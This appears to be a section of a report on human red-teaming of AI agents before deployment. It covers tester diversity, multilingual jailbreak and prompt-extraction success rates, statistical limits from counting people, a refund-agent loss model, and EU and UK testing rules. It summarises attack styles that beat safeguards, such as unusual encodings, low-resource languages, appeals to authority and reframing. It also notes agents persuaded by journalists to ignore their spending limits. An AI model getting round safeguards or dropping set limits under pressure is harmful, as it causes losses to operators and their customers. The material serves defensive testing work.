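A fair test would also compare each prediction with the simple assumption that the score against people will equal the machine score. If people succeed 64% of the time with the agent in the example, that assumption is off by 11 points, while a prediction of 66% based on how real customers behave is off by two. One accurate prediction could be luck, so researchers would need to repeat the comparison on many systems, including some where the conditions imply that the machine score is about right.

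Even predicting only the direction, whether a machine score is too high or too low, would be informative. If the conditions didn't help predict the direction and both directions were equally likely, a tester would get at least 15 of 20 right only about 2% of the time. But machine scores may be too high more often than too low, so the tester would also have to do better than someone who always guessed "too high".

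## Using varied human testers in a decision to deploy

Anyone who predicts how a system will do against people needs to check the prediction with human testers, preferably before release. As the shop trials and the attacks on KataGo showed, people also try things that a test's designers left out, and their attempts show which of the weaknesses found by machines a person can exploit.

*Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also supports human competitions, because fixed sets of attacks go out of date. It adds that more capable models were not always harder to hijack in the competition Dziemian's team organised. A company therefore can't judge an agent's security from its scores on other tasks.

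### Whom to recruit

A customer-service agent that can issue refunds will meet honest customers, dishonest ones and perhaps a few people who specialise in manipulating language models. No single kind of tester can stand in for all of them:

| Tester | What they are likely to find | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customers | Misunderstandings, valid claims refused | The same view as any customer |
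| Domain experts, such as former fraud investigators | False claims that sound plausible | The refund policy and past cases |
| Exploit specialists | Ways to override the agent's instructions | Those instructions, a list of its tools, logs |
| Speakers of other languages and dialects | Requests that the agent misreads or its safeguards miss | The product in their language, and judges who speak it |

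Developers seldom recruit this widely. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) reports interviews with 22 people who work on red-teaming, none of whom had collaborated on it with experts from outside computer science. The 1,000 attack prompts in Scale AI's *Adversarial Robustness*, a 2024 ranking of models, came from ten full-time red-teamers. Their backgrounds ranged from chemistry to music education, but all ten were specialists who had passed three rounds of interviews testing their skill at attacking models, so they can't be expected to behave like customers.

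A cheaper option is to have a language model write attacks in the voices of invented people. In *PersonaTeaming* (2025), invented red-teamers succeeded about 45% more often than the automated method they were built on, though in only 16% of attempts. Invented ordinary users produced more varied prompts than that method but succeeded less often. The researchers warn that such characters are far from real experience and can be stereotypes.

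### Whether diversity changes what testers find

*STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) tested the common assumption that people are best at attacking a model on subjects close to their own lives. In the study, 225 people held 8,360 conversations with a language model and tried to make it break a safety rule. Some of the tasks were to draw out hate speech or stereotypes about a particular group. Members of that group carried out half of these attacks and outsiders the other half, and there was no significant difference in how often the two succeeded.

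Who judged the conversations mattered more. Members of the targeted group thought the model had broken the hate-speech rule in 50% of cases, and outsiders thought so in 41%. For stereotypes, the figures were 44% and 41%, a gap that could easily be chance. Only 17% of the conversations had both kinds of judge, so part of the hate-speech gap may come from differences between the conversations.

Weidinger and colleagues also compared the topics of their testers' conversations with those of two earlier red-teaming exercises and with real conversations that users had flagged because the model did something undesirable. Two groups of topics, one about advice and recommendations and the other about images and software, made up 44% of the flagged conversations but less than 1% of the conversations from the three exercises combined.

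Some of this difference is deliberate, since the organisers asked testers to look for particular harms, and the testers in STAR couldn't upload files. It is still a large opponent-pool shift, even though every tester was human, and adding more red-teamers of the same kind would not have corrected it.

The evidence is stronger for language. In 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) ran a contest in which 54 experts from nine Asian countries acted as ordinary users and looked for biased answers. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), 69.4% of the successful prompts were in regional languages and the rest in English. IMDA cautions that the testers' fluency affected this figure. The figure is also a share of successes, not a success rate, so it could partly reflect more attempts in those languages.

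A second contest, in January 2026, allowed a better comparison. More than 80 testers from 14 countries tried to extract hidden text from seven simulated apps in English, then or beforehand from the same seven apps in a regional language. IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) gives success rates per attempt for four types of attack:

| Type of attack | English | Regional languages |
|---|---|---|
| Wording whose aim the app fails to recognise | 48.2% | 58.9% |
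| Unusual characters or encodings | 21.6% | 52.5% |
| Appeals to manners or authority | 37.6% | 26.3% |
| Presenting the request as a different task | 46.3% | 47.3% |

One type worked more than twice as well in regional languages, while another worked less well. The weaknesses also differed between regional languages. Testers from Vietnam solved their easy puzzles within 30 minutes, but the same approach worked much less well on apps in other languages, such as Malay. A company therefore can't test one language besides English and assume the others will be similar.

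In the most extreme case, reported in IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), one participant needed 58 techniques and more than an hour to get the protected text from an app in English, but got it at once in Khmer with a simple question. This is a single case, and both models behind the apps were fairly small open ones. Stronger models may have smaller gaps between languages.

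In *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (Marx and Dunaiski, 2026), native speakers also had a higher success rate than machine translation, at 75.8% compared with 59.8%. Marx and Dunaiski credit the better translations, but the rate in English also rose, by 15 points, and English needed no translation. Much of the gain probably came from people adapting to the model's replies.

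Finding such testers can be hard. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) notes that qualified people are particularly scarce for Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, and that the standard sets of attacks exist only in English. Translating those sets would only partly solve the problem because false claims vary with culture as well as language, as *Anecdoctoring* (2025) points out.

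Varied testers matter for ordinary service too. In Seshadri and colleagues' τ-bench trial, the gap in the agent's success rate between speakers of Standard American English and African American English grew with age. Among people aged 55 and over, the rate was 52.1% for Standard American English speakers and 33.4% for African American English speakers, although the latter group had only 22 people. A test with only young participants would have missed most of that gap.

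### Access, time, pay and sharing

Testers who have only a customer's access can measure what customers are able to do. Exploit specialists should get more access, including a version of the system with its outer safeguards turned off. If a filter blocks every attack, testers who try only the complete system learn little about what would happen if somebody got past the filter.

Short sessions can make a system look safer than it is. The testers in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) struggled at first, but they improved quickly after one success and reused the pattern that had worked. A tester whose session ends just before that first success counts as a failure. The Singapore contest lasted three hours, and only six people solved every puzzle in both languages. Organisers should therefore record how long each success took and let some testers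 continue for days.

Pay affects what testers look for. Weidinger and colleagues paid by the hour so that nobody had a reason to rush, but hourly pay also doesn't reward persistence. Nasr and colleagues offered $14,600 to the top seven of about 500 entrants, with more than half going to the winner, so most entrants could expect nothing. They also offered prizes for the shortest attacks. IMDA rewarded speed by giving the most points to the first person to solve a puzzle and fewer to each later solver.

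For a release decision, it would be better to pay every tester an hourly wage, plus a bonus for each new kind of weakness and a second bonus if a stranger can repeat the exploit from written instructions. The developer most needs to know what kinds of weakness exist and whether other people can exploit them, and the bonuses reward testers for finding out both. Testers would earn nothing extra for submitting many versions of one idea.

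Organisers also have to decide whether testers may talk to each other. IMDA banned sharing and gave each person different hidden text, so that nobody could submit another tester's answer. This keeps the results independent, which matters for the calculations below. But real attackers share what they find, and the testers in *Dark and Bright Side* said that other participants' successful prompts would have helped them more than the general templates they received. The simplest solution is to have people work alone first and then pool their notes. This lets organisers measure both how many people can find an exploit and how many can use one that someone else found.

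### Counting people instead of games

Suppose a system plays 300 independent games and never fails. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)^300. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%. For n clean trials, it is:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 300 games this gives 1.0%. The calculation assumes that each game is a fresh draw, but if three people played 100 games each, the test has sampled only three people's ideas. To limit the share of people who can find an exploit, n has to be the number of people:

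| People tested, none successful | Upper limit on the share able to find an exploit |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A test with three people and 300 games therefore can't rule out that most people could beat the system. Scale AI's 1,000 prompts came from ten people, so even if every prompt had failed, the upper limit on the share of people who could succeed would have been 26%. The true limit would have been higher, because the ten worked together on site and shared methods.

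These limits apply only to people like the testers, with the same access and time. They also assume that anyone capable of finding the exploit would find it during the session. If a capable person would find it only half the time, the limit for 60 people rises from 4.9% to 9.7%.

A limit for the whole group also does not apply to each part of it. If the 60 testers are split equally among six languages, each language has ten testers and a limit of 26%. A developer who wants a 5% limit for each of the six languages needs about 360 testers.

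When some attempts succeed, the number of people still matters. Suppose each person makes k attempts, and ρ is the correlation between two attempts by the same person, from 0 if the person makes no difference to 1 if all their attempts end the same way. The attempts are then worth only this many independent ones:

effective number = total attempts / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0.2, 300 attempts by 60 people are equivalent to about 167 independent ones, while 300 attempts by three people are equivalent to about 14. A correlation of that size is plausible. The three isiZulu speakers in Marx and Dunaiski's study had success rates from 29% to 79%. Each judged their own conversations, so some of the range may come from different standards, but the range is far too wide to be due to chance alone.

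### A sequence of tests

It makes sense for developers to run cheap tests first and save the scarcest resource, people who have never seen the system, for the version they hope to release.

1. An automated attacker that adapts to the system searches for weaknesses, and the developer fixes the obvious ones.
2. Human testers join. Some get the automated attacker's finds and try to repeat or simplify them. The others start without them, so that the machine's ideas don't limit theirs.
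3. The developer repairs the whole class of weakness, as far as possible, and not just the examples. Fixing the known loops was not enough for KataGo.
4. Fresh testers try the repaired version. The earlier testers can check whether their own attacks still work, but only the newcomers count towards the upper limit.
5. The developer releases the system to a small share of users, with low spending limits, close monitoring and a quick way to turn it off.
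6. Anyone who reports a new weakness gets a reward, which should be worth more than that person could gain by using it.

Automated attackers need replacing too if the system has trained against them, as GPT-5.6 had against GPT-Red. Dziemian and colleagues plan to update their results every quarter through further competitions, which would bring in new attacks and probably new people.

Repeating step 4 until a round finds no exploits makes the result less reliable. Suppose 5% of people can always find some exploit, whatever the developer repairs. One round with 60 fresh testers then has about a 5% chance of finding nothing, but over ten rounds the chance that at least one finds nothing is about 38%. A developer who reports only the final round will make the system look safer than the evidence justifies. The decision should also take into account the number of earlier rounds and what they found.

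### Whether to release a refund agent

An upper limit of 4.9% can be perfectly acceptable for one system and far too high for another. It depends on how much damage each use of an exploit does, how often one person can repeat it, how quickly the operator can stop it and whether the damage can be undone. For an agent that handles money, a rough estimate is:

loss = people who use the exploit × uses per person × cost per use × share the operator can't recover

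The number of times an exploit can be used reflects both how reliably it works and how quickly it is fixed. In the 2026 Singapore contest, identical prompts sometimes produced a leak and sometimes didn't, so an exploit that fails once may still work on another try.

Suppose 10,000 customers a month contact an online shop's agent, and 200 of them would take a refund they aren't owed if they knew how. After the shop repairs the agent, 60 fresh testers all fail to get such a refund. If the 200 customers are no better at this than the testers, up to 4.9% of them, or about ten people, might still find a way. If one of the ten posts the method online, all 200 might use it.

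The shop considers two sets of rules. Under the loose rules, the agent can pay up to $200 immediately, and the shop would need ten days to notice and stop abuse. Under the tight rules, the agent can pay each customer up to $50 once a month. The shop holds each payment for three days and expects to catch half of the false claims in that time.

| | Loose rules | Tight rules |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per use | $200 | $50 |
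| Uses per person | 10 (one a day) | 1 |
| Share not recovered | 100% | 50% |
| Loss per person | $2,000 | $25 |
| Loss if ten people find the exploit | $20,000 | $250 |
| Loss if all 200 learn it | $400,000 | $5,000 |

If the agent saves $15,000 a month in staff time, the shop should not release it under the loose rules, even after the clean test. Under the tight rules, it can release the agent, because the savings cover the loss even if everyone learns the exploit. The loss would reach $15,000 only if there were three times as many dishonest customers as the estimated 200.

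Ordinary software has to enforce these limits, because a customer may persuade the language model to ignore them, as the journalists did with both Claudius and its manager. The limit per customer fails if one person can open fifty accounts. The testers should therefore try that, and the shop should set a daily refund total above which staff approve every refund.

The shop needs a separate test with honest customers. The tight rules limit how much the shop loses to abuse, but they don't help a customer with a valid claim whose messages the agent misunderstands. The test should report results by language and dialect, and customers should have an easy way to reach a person. The shop could then raise the limits gradually if losses stay low.

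Some harms leave much less room for error. If the same agent could reveal other customers' home addresses, one success might do serious damage, and no one could take the information back. To show that fewer than one person in 100,000 could manage it, the shop would need about 300,000 testers to try and all fail. The shop would do better to give the agent no access to those addresses.

The decision can also depend on how quickly developers can fix the agent. Libratus's developers could make repairs overnight, but a company that needs three months to update its agent should demand a much stronger test result, or stricter limits, before release.

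### What rules and testing bodies require

The most detailed official requirements are in the safety chapter of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. Companies that sign the code commit to assessing a model's risks before putting it on the market, and to releasing it only if they judge the risks acceptable. Their tests must include open-ended exploration. The chapter lists red-teaming as one suitable method but doesn't specify how many human testers to use.

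Several provisions address unrepresentative opponents. Tests must have "external validity", meaning their results represent how the model behaves outside the test. A company can show this by documenting how the test differs from real use and how varied the test conditions are. Testers must also be at least as good at drawing out a model's abilities as the people likely to misuse it, and must check whether safeguards still work under attack.

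The Code also says that test teams should, where appropriate, get the model version with the fewest safeguards, and that at least 20 business days is suitable for most tests. It requires independent outside evaluators unless the model is similar to, or safer than, one already judged safe, or the company searched early for qualified evaluators and couldn't appoint any. In the second case, the company must allow for the extra uncertainty.

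After release, companies must give enough independent evaluators free access and must not retaliate against those who follow certain rules. Companies normally can't delay publication of a finding by more than 30 business days. The Code also lists gradual release and rewards for reported weaknesses, but only as examples of what a company might do.

The qualifications for test teams favour specialists, such as people with a PhD or three years of relevant work. Those criteria would not lead a company to recruit ordinary customers or speakers of Khmer, although the Code mentions surveys and community consultations as ways to gather background information.

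The Code's safety chapter matters only to the few companies with the most advanced models, according to the European Commission. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the Code's signatories. Lawfare adds that the EU's AI Office can commission independent evaluations and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the underlying law. The Office's power to enforce the rules for these models began on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

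The shop in the example would probably not have to follow any of this testing procedure, because it uses a model but did not develop it. The safety chapter also deals with large-scale dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control, not mistaken refunds. The shop would still have to tell customers in the EU that they are talking to an AI.

Government bodies in the United States and Britain have taken part in large tests that use human testers. CAISI helped design the analysis of the competition that Dziemian's team organised, and will receive the competition's data, including the attack strategies. The UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind sponsored the earlier competition described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*. That competition ran for a month in 2025, with the models' names concealed. Automated judges made the first decisions, and the institute's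 experts ruled on appeals.

These competitions were research exercises, and release did not depend on them. The UK government also has a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), which sets basic security requirements and covers dangers such as prompt injection. The government intends it to form the basis of an international standard.

Developers vary in how much control they give outside testers. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) records what companies disclose about this. One company, apparently Google DeepMind from the terms it uses, lets outside testers choose their methods and doesn't keep records of their prompts unless they agree to share them. But the company's own experts rate how serious the findings are and write the reports, so outsiders have less say in what the company concludes from the tests.

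### Cost, harm and false confidence

Human testing is expensive. Paying sixty people $30 an hour for three hours would cost $5,400, or $32,400 in six languages, before bonuses and judges. IMDA found judging the hardest part of its first contest and is looking for ways to automate more of it. A small company therefore has good reason to set strict limits on what an agent can do, since a limit enforced by software costs little and works in every language. Large human tests make more sense where such limits would make the product useless.

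Testing can also harm the testers. In *Dark and Bright Side*, participants tried to make models produce stereotypes about their own group, and ended up more distressed, more conscious of stigma and thinking less of the group. The STAR results suggest that developers can reduce this harm by not asking members of the targeted group to write the attacks, since outsiders attacked about as successfully. Members are harder to replace as judges of the results. Reading those results can also be upsetting, so judging should be voluntary, with breaks and the right to stop.

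Human judgements of the same response can be inconsistent. In the first Singapore contest, trained judges accepted only 60% of the responses that testers at the event had flagged as biased, and this rate varied considerably between countries. In STAR, the judges' agreement score was 0.50, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A third judge stepped in when two disagreed sharply, but the original ratings stayed on record because some disagreements reflected real differences in experience.

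Other tests can avoid the problem by defining success more clearly. IMDA did this in 2026 by hiding a piece of text that a tester either obtained or didn't. For a refund agent, success can mean that the agent paid money it should not have. Results may still differ between groups of testers, which is another reason to count people and to test with more than one group.

The most serious risk may be that a company treats a clean test as proof of safety. The statement "300 red-team attempts all failed" leaves out most of what a reader needs to judge the result. A better statement would be that 60 English-speaking customers tried for three hours each, with no special access, after two earlier rounds had led to repairs, and none succeeded. Up to about 5% of similar customers might still be able to succeed, and the test did not cover people who speak other languages or have a month to try.
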